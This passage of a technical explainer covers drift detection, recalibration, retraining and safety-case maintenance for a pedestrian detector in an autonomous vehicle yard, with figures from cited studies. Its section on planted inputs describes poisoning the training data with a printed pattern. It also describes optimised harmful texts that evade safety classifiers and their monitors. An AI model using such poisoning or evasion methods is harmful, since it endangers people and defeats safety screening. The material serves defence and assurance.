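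The theory also shows that if the data can change by at most Δ per input and the operator tolerates an average error of ε in the estimated accuracy, the necessary labelling rate grows in proportion to Δ/ε³, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about eight times as many labels, and no policy can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The study assumes that labels arrive at once and are always right, but the yard's labels arrive late and are sometimes wrong. The yard can still use its anomaly score to set how many frames to label, as long as it chooses the frames at random.

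### Diagnosing the cause with several martingales

Hindy and colleagues diagnose a shift by running several recency-prediction martingales at once, each monitoring a different part of the system. A martingale grows when a network can tell new data from old. One tracks the input images, another tracks the system's outputs, and others could track any intermediate result. The first monitor to raise an alarm indicates the cause.

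They tested this in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic graphics. An aircraft taxis along a runway while a model uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The first shift, sensor degradation, added random noise to the images. The second, a new environment, added 200 image sequences from Kennedy airport in New York, which was not in the training data. Over 100 trials, the new monitors needed an average of 14.9 samples to detect the noise and 21.7 to detect the new airport. Conformal martingales needed 38.1 and 62.8. Neither method raised a false alarm, missed a shift or identified the wrong one.

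After each alarm, the researchers applied a remedy and measured the model's mean squared error on the next 100 samples. The right remedy for noise was a new sensor. For the new airport, it was retraining with extra weight on recent samples. The wrong remedy was the one meant for the other shift, and the generic remedy was retraining with equal weight on all samples.

| Remedy | Error after sensor degradation | Error at the new airport |
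|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Generic retraining | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Wrong remedy | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Right remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The error before either shift was 0.17. A new sensor had almost no effect on the error at the new airport. Retraining helped somewhat with the noisy camera, but it left the error more than twice as high as a new sensor did. A team that retrains after every alarm may therefore see an improvement and miss a fault such as a dirty lens.

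A longer simulation compared targeted repairs with scheduled maintenance, which applied every remedy at fixed intervals whether or not anything had changed. Shifts occurred at random. The intervals below are in simulation steps, and the crash figures are averages over runs of about 1,000 steps.

| Average interval between shifts | Maintenance interval | Error: monitors | Error: schedule | Crashes: monitors | Crashes: schedule |
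|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0 | 3.5 |

The crashes happened when a shift came soon after a maintenance round, because an unrepaired shift could cause a crash within 45 steps. In the middle row, the schedule gave the lower average error but still allowed 3.8 crashes, so average error was a poor guide to safety.

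The small differences in error mean little, because the monitors' errors in the first two rows differ by 0.022 when they should be equal, since the monitors don't depend on the maintenance interval. The simulation also favoured the monitors, because it contained only the two shifts they were built for, each with a known remedy.

The order of the alarms matters because one shift eventually sets off several monitors. In a further test, noise triggered the sensor monitor after 15.5 samples on average and the environment monitor after 26.2. A third monitor, for brightness, was the first to detect a brightness change in 89% of trials, and the sensor monitor was first in the rest. The martingale's 1% limit on false alarms applies to each monitor, but not to the diagnosis.

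In the yard, dirt on the lenses would change the images first, while the canteen would mainly change how often the detector reports a person. The steel barriers might set off neither monitor. The engineers therefore have to combine the monitors with the labels:

| What the engineers find | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle's images have changed | Dirty or damaged camera | Clean or replace it |
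| Replayed frames give new outputs | Software fault | Repair it or restore the old release |
| Images have changed, errors haven't | Repainted sheds | Leave the model alone and update the reference sample |
| Errors are up, and hard or rare cases are more common | Winter, the canteen | Adjust thresholds, or retrain with more such cases |
| Errors are up on familiar-looking frames | Steel barriers | Correct the old labels, then retrain |

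### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration changes how the system uses the model's scores and leaves the model itself alone. The canteen is a good case for it. The share of frames with a pedestrian has risen from 1% to 3%, so the odds of a person have risen from 1/99 to 3/97, or by a factor of 3.06. If the scores were accurate before and pedestrians look the same, the correction is

new odds = old odds × 3.06

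A frame that the detector scores as 25% "person" has odds of 1/3, which the formula raises to about 1.02, or a probability of about 50%. A vehicle that used to brake at a score of 50% should now brake at 25%. If the canteen closes, the formula would raise the threshold again, but the yard has little to gain from making its vehicles less cautious and can leave the threshold low.

Some forms of recalibration can't correct wrong answers. Temperature scaling divides all the model's raw scores by one number to make its confidence more realistic, but doesn't change which answer ranks first. It helps only if the system acts on the confidence, for example by handing uncertain frames to an operator.

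Leong tested a more ambitious adaptation on four safety classifiers. After an alarm, the software switches from single answers to conformal prediction sets. It uses labelled reference cases to build sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, and it abstains if a set doesn't contain exactly one answer. A shift breaks the 90% guarantee, so the software reweights the reference cases to try to restore it, much as WATCH does. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer when the shift consisted of reworded harmful requests.

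| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. The software estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with a few hundred examples the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every old case then looked completely unlike the new data, so the software gave them all the minimum weight of 0.1, which had the same effect as not weighting them. The system did not report a fault.

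Condensing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights largely fixed this on another shift, a collection of real attempts to get around safety rules. The share of sets with the right answer rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong didn't test this remedy on the reworded requests. The method still has no guarantee, because the weights are estimates and the reference cases were all harmless while the new ones were all harmful. The yard's 512-number embeddings carry the same risk, so its engineers should check that the weights differ before relying on them.

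Alarm thresholds also need recalibration. Leong's Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor used thresholds set on 50 streams without a shift. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it both raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching unshifted stream. When the ordinary traffic for one classifier came from five sources instead of one, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. These thresholds limit false alarms only for the traffic and stream lengths used in calibration, and they do not guarantee a limit over years of operation.

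### Operating under a risk certificate

Instead of waiting for proof of harm, the operator can demand regular proof of safety. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a controller named Drift2Act that works this way. It draws n inputs at random from a recent window of 1,024, obtains their labels and calculates an upper bound on the window's error rate:

U = (share of errors among the n labels) + √( ln(π²n²/(6δₜ)) / (2n) )

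Here δₜ is the share of the permitted failure probability that the controller assigns to check t. The shares shrink as 1/t², so their sum never exceeds the permitted total, which is 5% in the experiments.

If U is at or below a set limit, the system keeps running and the controller may make minor corrections, such as recalibrating the model or updating it slightly on unlabelled inputs. If U is above the limit, the system passes inputs to people, and the controller schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

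With at least 95% probability, the true error rate of the window is at or below U at every check. This holds for every kind of shift, even if the controller uses earlier results to decide how many labels to request, provided the labelled inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the window. The certificate describes an average over past inputs. Labels arrived 50 steps late in the experiments, so a sudden change could do harm before the affected inputs entered the window, and older inputs would at first mask its effect on the average.

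In a simulated stream of tissue images from several hospitals, Lamaakal and colleagues report no violations of a 20% error limit with the certificate, 7 without it and 9 with scheduled retraining. They define a violation as a step with the error rate above the limit, and recovery time as the number of steps after a shift until the rate is back at or below it. By these definitions, the certified controller can't have had both no violations and the reported recovery time of 62 steps.

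The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time, and for n = 64 the square root is at least 0.31, so U would exceed the limit of 0.20 even if all 64 answers were right. The system would never leave its fallback unless it pools labels in a way that the published algorithm doesn't describe. The mathematical guarantee is sound, but these results are weak evidence of how well the controller works.

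The bound is also far too loose for the yard. With this formula, certifying that an error rate of 0.5% is below 0.7% takes more than four million labels, because the formula allows for losses that vary as much as possible, while errors at a rate of 0.5% vary little. An exact binomial bound needs about 5,000 labels for one check at a fixed time, or ten days of labelling at 500 frames a day. For repeated checks, the yard could use the betting bounds described earlier, which are also tighter when losses vary little.

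### When retraining is worth its cost

Suppose retraining would avoid r wrong frames a day, the new conditions will last another D days, and labelling, training and approval take L days. If K is the cost of all this work, expressed as the number of wrong frames that would do equal harm, retraining pays when

r × (D − L) > K

With illustrative figures of r = 3,000, D = 60, L = 20 and K = 100,000, a winter retraining avoids 120,000 wrong frames, which is just enough to exceed K and make it worthwhile. If approval takes ten days longer, it avoids only 90,000 and is not worthwhile unless the yard can use the new version again next winter. For the steel barriers, r is 20,000 and the change is permanent, so retraining becomes worthwhile once the new version has been in service for five days. A missed person should count for much more than a false stop in these calculations.

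Slow deterioration suits a schedule. If the number of wrong frames grows by g a day and each retraining resets it, retraining every T days leaves an average excess of gT/2 a day and costs K/T a day. The total is lowest at

T = √(2K/g)

With g = 20 and K = 100,000, this is every 100 days. If K quadruples, the best interval only doubles. But a schedule responds too slowly to abrupt changes such as the barriers. The next retraining would be 50 days away on average, and the barriers would cause a million extra wrong frames by then, so the yard needs alarms as well.

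In the comparison by Gower-Winter and colleagues, neither alarm-triggered nor scheduled retraining was more accurate on every stream, and the cost of approval was left out. Lamaakal and colleagues do include costs, which they assume to be 12 units for retraining, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version, 0.2 for recalibration and 0.05 for a label. On these assumptions, retraining costs as much as 240 labels, which the yard's labeller produces in two hours. Retraining would cost the yard far more than that once safety approval was included, which would strengthen the case for trying other remedies first.

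### Labelling and dividing the stored cases

Once the engineers decide to retrain, the stored frames need labels. Labelling a full critical buffer of 100,000 frames would take more than 800 hours, so the engineers can first use a method like DS-SCOD to pick a varied subset. They also have to relabel or remove the old training frames that show the soft dividers.

The labelled cases then go into a training set and a held-out case set, which only serves to test new versions. If software assigns each frame at random, with 80% going to training, near-duplicates end up on both sides. For an event with 20 frames, the chance that they all land on the same side is

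0.8²⁰ + 0.2²⁰ = 1.2%

About 99% of events would therefore leak into the test. Suppose the new version is right on 95% of frames whose neighbours it has trained on, but on only 70% of frames from new events. Its score on the random division would be close to 95%, but its accuracy in the yard would be 70%.

The defence is to assign each event as a whole to either the training set or the held-out set. All frames from one vehicle within a few minutes belong together, and so do frames of the same foil-wrapped trailer on different days. Holding out complete weeks or bays is stricter, because it also keeps events that share weather or background in the same set. The sample size is the number of held-out events. If the new version handles 100 held-out events without a failure, its failure rate on such events is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. Treating their 2,000 frames as independent would give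 a bound of 0.15%, which is twenty times too low.

Data leaks are easy to miss, even in careful work. Leong discloses that one of the streams used to set each alarm threshold held the same 500 prompts as every stream used to measure false alarms, so the false-alarm rates aren't an independent test of the thresholds. In another experiment, 14 detections came from reusing the same 22 texts, so they don't count as 14 separate events.

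Repeated use also makes a held-out set less reliable. Suppose engineers try 20 versions that all handle 90% of such events, and test each on 100 events. The scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, so if they vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 95 or 96% by luck. The yard should keep some events for a single final test and add new ones after each release.

### Mixing the data without causing false stops

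A training set made only of critical frames would teach the model that danger is everywhere. Suppose people are in the path in 20% of the new training set, compared with 1% of frames in operation. The model learns the higher share, and its scores overstate the odds of a person by a factor of

(20/80) / (1/99) = 24.75

A score of 50% then means a true probability of about 4%. Vehicles that brake at 50% would repeatedly stop for shadows and wet patches, and people would learn to ignore or override these stops.

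Inverse-probability weights correct the imbalance in principle, but they can cancel the benefit of the critical buffer. In the earlier example, the store held 2,000 triggered frames with a weight of 1 and 998 others with a weight of 1,000. The triggered frames account for 0.2% of the total weight, so they would have little effect on training.

A compromise is to train with more weight on critical frames than their share in operation, and to correct the scores afterwards. Dividing the odds by 24.75 would be exact if the people in stored frames looked like people in general. But the triggers select a larger share of difficult cases, so the yard should set the final threshold on labelled random frames. Shadow mode then provides a check that needs no labels. If the old version reports a person in 1.2% of frames and the new one in 4% of the same frames, the new version is probably too sensitive.

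Retraining should also give recent data extra weight after a real change. In the experiment by Hindy and colleagues, this roughly halved the error at the new airport compared with generic retraining. The error was measured only on samples recorded after the shift, so the result doesn't show how well the model still handled the old runway.

### Checking for forgetting

A network trained mainly on new cases can lose abilities it had before, because it uses the same weights for old and new cases. The usual way to prevent this, as in the continual-learning experiments, is to mix in old data. The yard should therefore keep summer frames in its winter training set, along with a fresh random sample.

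An overall error rate can hide the loss, since a gain in the dark may outweigh a decline in bright sun. The held-out set needs separate groups for season, light, bay and type of event, and the old and new versions should be tested on the same cases. Only cases that exactly one version gets right help distinguish the two. Suppose the new version corrects 10 of the old version's mistakes on 2,000 held-out summer cases and makes 26 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split of the 36 cases at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence of forgetting, even though accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

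The engineers can respond by adding more old data or by keeping the old version of the model for summer. When they compare many groups, some will look worse by chance, so they should apply a Bonferroni correction or check a second set of cases before drawing any conclusion.

### Labels that depend on the model's own actions

The detector influences the data it later learns from. When a vehicle brakes for a shadow, no collision follows, and software that labels such stops automatically may record that the braking prevented one. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 emergency stops a day, 300 of them for shadows. Labelling every stop "person" would train the next version to classify shadows as people, and it would stop for more of them. The software may also record a clear path if the detector misses a person who then jumps aside, and nobody reports it.

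Labels should therefore come from someone who looks at the images without seeing the detector's output. Randomly drawn frames also help, because they enter the store regardless of what the vehicle did, but they don't remove every feedback effect. If the new version brakes earlier, people may start walking closer to the vehicles. Frames recorded under the old version can't show this change, so detecting it requires monitoring after the release.

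A language model contaminated part of Leong's dataset. It was asked to reword harmful requests but refused some of them, and its refusals were added to the dataset as harmful requests. In a manual review of 50 examples, about 14 to 20% were refusals. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify changed the detection times only slightly, but a classifier trained on such data would learn to treat polite refusals as dangerous. Reading 50 random examples before each retraining is a quick way to guard against this.

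### Planted inputs

Someone who knows that hard braking makes a vehicle keep its frames can choose what enters the critical buffer. They could flood it with staged events. Fifty events of 20 frames each add 1,000 frames, half as many as the triggers keep on a normal day, and can push out genuine cases. A subtler attack, called poisoning, tries to teach the model something false. The attacker could place a printed pattern beside a clear path and make vehicles brake there repeatedly. The labeller would correctly mark the frames "clear path", but the next version of the model may learn that the pattern means it is safe to drive, which would endanger anyone wearing the pattern.

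Correct labels don't protect against this attack, so the yard has to limit how much any one source can contribute. It can cap the number of frames per event, place and day, and record where each frame came from so that engineers can remove a suspicious group and retrain. The random buffer is much harder to flood. A thousand planted frames make up 0.1% of a day's million frames, so a random sample of 500 would include an average of 0.5 planted frames. The attack therefore barely changes estimates of the error rate, but the sample would rarely reveal it.

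A second model can screen the frames before training. The evidence comes from attacks on running classifiers, not on their training data. Leong tested 49 harmful texts whose endings an algorithm had optimised until one classifier rated the texts safe. A second classifier, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of them, and the best alternative flagged 46. In a related test with 22 such texts, a monitor on the targeted classifier's own scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

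Screening is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. When the attack targeted both classifiers, both scored 11 of the 20 final texts as "safe". The yard should therefore keep the screening model secret and train it on older data that the attacker could not have influenced. If the current detector and the screening model disagree on a cluster of stored frames from one place, a person should look at that place before the frames enter the training set.

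## Updating the safety case

Distribution shift and retraining each leave parts of the safety case without valid evidence. The yard's safety engineers have to identify those parts before the yard can release a retrained detector.

A safety case might claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians at dusk. This claim can be tested by counting encounters, where an encounter is one person entering a vehicle's path in the hour around sunset. A miss is an encounter in which the detector doesn't report the person in time for the vehicle to stop. Counting encounters avoids treating 20 frames of one person as 20 tests.

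The evidence (again with invented figures) is a test of version 7 of the detector on 1,000 held-out dusk encounters from last autumn. It missed 4, so the miss rate is below about 0.91% at 95% confidence, which is just enough for the claim. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- Tonight's encounters resemble last autumn's in light, weather, clothing and distance.
- The 1,000 encounters are independent of one another.
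- The labels are right, and the collection includes people whom the detector missed.
- The vehicles run version 7 with the same cameras, braking threshold and top speed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing such assumptions as a contract that lists the conditions a component needs and the properties its output has when they are met. Engineers update the contract together with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, makes a system's assured status depend on repeating the checks periodically or after certain events.

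The claim also needs a safety performance indicator. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) reports that the idea entered the field of autonomous vehicles through UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator belongs to a claim, and a value beyond its threshold counts against that claim. Lagging indicators, such as collisions and operator takeovers, record past failures. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence answers, can give an earlier warning.

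To check the dusk claim, the yard could compare the detector with a motion sensor and allow the detector to miss at most one person in every 100 dusk encounters that the sensor registers. If the true miss rate is 0.4%, the detector will exceed this limit by chance in about 6% of these sets of 100. If the rate rises to 2%, it will exceed the limit in about 60% of them. The comparison can't count people whom both devices miss, so the yard still needs labelled random frames.

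### What a shift or a new version invalidates

| Part of the argument | After a confirmed shift to winter, with version 7 | After an update to version 8, with conditions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 misses in 1,000 encounters | True of last autumn, but not evidence about snow | Not evidence about version 8 |
| Held-out encounters | Need winter cases | Still usable, if version 8 didn't train on them |
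| Past values of the indicator | Describe other conditions | Describe another model |
| Drift detector's settings | Need a winter reference sample | Need new thresholds if the test uses the model's outputs or embeddings |
| Braking tests | Need repeating on ice | Still valid, if version 8 is as fast and uses the same threshold |

Some shifts leave a claim intact but undermine a higher-level claim that depends on it. The canteen, for example, triples the expected number of misses without changing the miss rate per pedestrian. A claim about collisions per year would then fail even though every test result supporting it remained valid. Engineers therefore have to check how a shift affects higher-level claims as well as the evidence.

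### Quick penalties and slow recovery

Herd and Heinemann propose updating confidence in a claim automatically as the indicator produces new values. They use subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs, in which an *opinion* about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

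where W, usually 2, sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks. The three numbers add up to 1.

Herd and Heinemann's example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives b = 0.956, d = 0.043 and u = 0.001. They then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

In a driving simulator, the monitor examines windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each window, the software adds the new successes and failures to the old ones. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to v, the window's own disbelief. If the share moved equals v, this step is

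b′ = b(1 − v), d′ = d + bv, u′ = u

A window without failures has v = 0, so confidence grows slowly as evidence accumulates, but any failure brings an immediate penalty. Herd and Heinemann chose this non-Bayesian rule because a violation calls for prompt action, while its absence is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose the yard applies the rule to windows of 100 dusk encounters, and the next window contains 2 misses, so v = 2/102. The table compares the rule's result with that of adding the counts, as Bayesian updating does.

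| Record before the window | Disbelief, counts only | Disbelief, with penalty | Encounters without a miss until disbelief is back at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 misses in 1,000 | 0.54% | 2.5% | about 1,640 |
| 400 misses in 100,000 | 0.40% | 2.4% | about 135,600 |

The penalty is almost the same in both rows, but recovery takes more than 80 times as long with the larger record. It should be faster with the larger record, because a long record with a low miss rate should make two misses less alarming.

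The problem builds up over time. Suppose the detector steadily misses 0.4% of people, well within the claim. Each window then moves an average of about 0.4% of the belief to disbelief, while new successes count for less and less as the record grows. On average, belief falls to about 0.82 after 10,000 encounters and 0.25 after 100,000, although the miss rate hasn't changed. The rule therefore needs to discount old evidence so that recovery doesn't slow down indefinitely. Herd and Heinemann mention discounting stale evidence as future work.

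The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an empty road raises confidence in the detector even though there was nothing to detect. In the yard, only encounters with a person should count as evidence.

The results come from a few simulated drives. Belief fell when the detector missed cones hidden behind other cones, then recovered slowly. It rose during a stretch without violations. Some uncertainty remained after a short night drive. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a real vehicle doesn't have. The method also assumes that windows are independent, but neighbouring ten-frame windows can show the same scene.

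### The case for Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating keeps the meaning of the numbers clear. If we start with a uniform prior, treating every miss rate as equally likely, then after s misses and r detections the miss rate has a Beta(s + 1, r + 1) distribution. The mean of this distribution approaches the true miss rate as data accumulate, provided that the true rate stays the same. The result doesn't depend on how the software divides the data into windows, unlike the result of the penalty rule, under which two misses move about 2% of the belief in a window of 100 encounters and 17% in a window of 10.

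Herd and Heinemann object that adding counts typically increases confidence even when a window contains violations. This is true of the uncertainty u, which shrinks with any new evidence, but the safety case depends on the probability that the miss rate is below 1%. That probability is about 97% after 4 misses in 1,000 encounters, and it falls to about 92% after 2 more misses in the next 100. If the yard requires 95%, the claim immediately stops meeting the requirement, and it takes about 80 more encounters without a miss to meet it again.

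However, a long record makes Bayesian updating slow to reflect a change. If the miss rate jumps to 3% after 400 misses in 100,000 encounters, the estimate is still only 0.43% after 1,000 more. One remedy is to multiply the old counts by 0.9 before adding each window of 100 encounters. If this is done from the start, the estimate reaches about 2.1% over the same 1,000 encounters. But the discounted record then carries the weight of only about 1,000 encounters, so even with no misses it can't support an upper bound on the miss rate much below 0.3%.

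The yard would do better to separate its estimate of the miss rate from its response to a miss. It can track the rate with a Bayesian estimate that uses discounting, and apply a fixed rule that restricts the vehicles after any missed person. The vehicles then slow down immediately, without the software having to count two misses as dozens.

### A separate estimate for each situation

A single miss rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide operation into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum

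P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

In the yard, the 1,000 held-out encounters might divide as follows. Each estimate is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), the mean of the Beta distribution.

| Dusk weather | Encounters | Misses | Estimated miss rate | Share in the test | Share in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 2 | 0.33% | 90% | 60% |
| Rain | 90 | 2 | 3.3% | 9% | 25% |
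| Snow | 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 1% | 15% |

The weighted estimate is 0.68% with the test's weather mix but 2.3% with December's, so the claim no longer has enough support. More than half of the December figure comes from snow, although the detector missed nobody in the ten snow cases. With so few cases, the snow estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the engineers should collect more snow encounters before concluding that the detector fails in snow.

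When the software cannot identify the current situation with certainty, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations by probability. If rain has a probability of 80% and dry weather 20%, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector and a large collection of dashcam images. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the people. It found 65.0% in clear daylight and 58.1% in rain at night, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, where CUBICS estimates a detection rate of 25%. The situation-based overall estimate had the same average as a single pooled estimate but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it also reflects the sparse data in rare situations.

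Herd and colleagues present fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or restricted operation, but their results are also evidence of a real weakness in finding people. If the 22 cases are independent, the 95% interval for the share of people found is about 8% to 45%, well below the share in clear daylight. Restricting operation in fog before testing further would be safer.

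The method depends on recognising the situation correctly. Assigning even a small number of clear-day results to foggy dawns visibly raised the estimate for fog, because there were few genuine foggy-dawn cases to outweigh them. Every added condition also multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with hardly any data. Within a situation, each miss counts equally, whether the person is nearby or far away and half hidden. CUBICS also does not discount old evidence, so its estimates can become too confident after a shift.

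### Feeding shift estimates into a risk model

A vehicle can also use evidence of shift to decide how to drive at that moment. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* does this in a simulated convoy in which vehicles read speed-limit signs. A Bayesian network, a model of how variables influence one another's probabilities, combines SafeML's check of whether an image resembles the training data with the predicted sign, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. For variables V₁ to Vₙ, the joint probability is

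P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Π P(Vᵢ | the variables that directly influence Vᵢ)

The network calculates the probabilities of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned model. The critical state had a probability of 4% when speed and distance were within their limits and SafeML gave no warning. A SafeML warning raised that probability to 54%, and the system switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the network still gave full safety the highest probability when a misread sign made an excessive speed look legal.

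The network reacted just as strongly to SafeML's false alarms. Two of the eight warnings in the reported comparison concerned signs that the classifier had identified correctly. The study considers such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe, but frequent ones would slow the yard's work. The study also gives contradictory versions of its warning rule. Under the equation, a warning is issued if any of the three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less, but in the text below it, a warning requires a p-value above 0.01 in all three.

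The 54% depends on the probabilities built into the network, and the study doesn't check it against how often a warning really means danger. The yard could estimate that from its own records. Suppose the detector misses 0.4% of people at dusk, and a shift warning accompanies 60% of the misses and 5% of the successful detections. Bayes' rule then gives

P(miss | warning) = (0.004 × 0.6) / (0.004 × 0.6 + 0.996 × 0.05) = 4.6%

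A miss is more than ten times as likely when the warning appears, which justifies slowing down. But more than 95% of warnings accompany a correct detection, so a warning shouldn't count as a failure in the safety case.

### How many cases a release needs

Before release, version 8 faces the held-out encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

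p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 encounters, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.99%, just low enough for the dusk claim. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a miss. If the yard records 50 encounters a day, the smaller test needs six days of data and the larger one about 600. The yard and the model will probably have changed before the larger test is complete.

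A version can be good enough and still fail the smaller test. With a true miss rate of 0.4%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through about 300 encounters without a miss. A larger test that tolerates a few misses is fairer and supports the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a 1% bound | Chance that a version with a 0.4% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 473 | 44% |
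| 2 | 628 | 54% |
| 4 | 913 | 70% |

The engineers have to choose a row before the test. If they start with 299 encounters and extend the test whenever the detector misses someone, the confidence level no longer holds.

The bound applies only to the population that the encounters represent. Three hundred dusk encounters from August provide no bound for December, and six consecutive evenings may all have had the same weather. Using only encounters from the critical buffer can bias the estimate in either direction, because they tend to be harder than average but leave out people who set off no trigger. The yard should therefore add encounters from random frames and the motion sensor, and weight all encounters according to their inclusion probabilities. The simple formula assumes equal weights, so a weighted sample needs a bound that accounts for the weights.

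Reusing the held-out set for several releases weakens the bound too. A version that misses 1% of people has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. If the engineers try 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 63%

Dividing the 5% error allowance among 20 attempts raises the requirement to about 600 encounters, which is feasible. However, this correction assumes that the engineers planned all 20 versions in advance. If they study the failures of one version and adjust the next to avoid them, only unused events kept for the final test can support the bound.

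### Shadow mode, staged release and rollback

If version 8 passes the held-out test, it then runs in shadow mode. The labeller checks encounters in which only one version reports a person, along with a random sample of the rest. Shadow mode tests version 8 in current weather and reveals software faults that tests on stored frames can't, such as answers that arrive too late. It doesn't show how people respond to version 8's braking, because the vehicles don't yet act on its output.

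In a staged release, version 8 controls a few vehicles first, then a larger group, then the whole fleet. If it controls a tenth of the fleet, a serious fault affects roughly a tenth of the encounters. But the first stage can't detect a small rise in misses. At 5 dusk encounters a day, 1,000 encounters take 200 days and would include on average only 8 misses at a miss rate of 0.8%, compared with 4 at 0.4%.

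Frequent events are more useful at this stage. If the fleet normally makes 300 unnecessary stops a day, a tenth of the fleet makes about 30 a day, and a rise to 60 would stand out within a day or two. The early stages should therefore use indicators such as unnecessary stops, late outputs and operator takeovers. The evidence on missed pedestrians has to come mainly from the held-out test and shadow mode.

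The conditions for a rollback, or return to the earlier version, have to be set before the release. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting on a fall in confidence only if it lasts for a set period, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. Waiting makes sense for noisy indicators, but the release should stop at once if the system fails to detect a person near a moving vehicle.

To return to version 7 quickly, the yard has to keep it together with its braking threshold, drift settings and safety argument. But version 7 may no longer be safe. If the yard retrained because version 7 reports the steel barriers as clear path, the fallback has to be either version 7 with the affected bays closed or no driverless operation.

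Software can enforce some of these conditions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes release systems that automatically block a model if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. Its review of 44 studies found that such mechanisms rarely connect live monitoring with human responsibility and the records that show compliance. Many of the studies offered designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic operation.

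### Two collisions with the same truck

An incident in Phoenix shows how a fleet operator can turn operational data into an update. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup was in an unusual orientation.

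Waymo developed and tested a fix, which it began installing on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. The whole fleet had it by 12 January 2024. In February, Waymo filed a formal recall of the earlier software with the US road safety regulator.

The case shows that an operator can identify a rare failure, test a repair and update a fleet within about a month. It also shows why failures across a fleet aren't independent. Both cars ran the same software and encountered the same truck, so the second collision added little evidence about the weakness beyond the first. A safety case that counted each vehicle as a separate test would overstate what a good record proves.

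The evidence for the full maintenance loop is weaker. Waymo discovered the problem through a collision, not a drift detector, and one unusual vehicle isn't a shift in the whole input stream. In its public account, Waymo says it validated the fix, but not how many cases it used or how its confidence in the software changed.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Their providers and professional users must keep those logs for at least six months. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the purpose as learning from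 use and correcting problems in time.

These duties aren't yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter of the Act, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the regulation also postponed the rules that define them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the duty to follow an official template for monitoring plans, so providers will have more freedom in how they write them.

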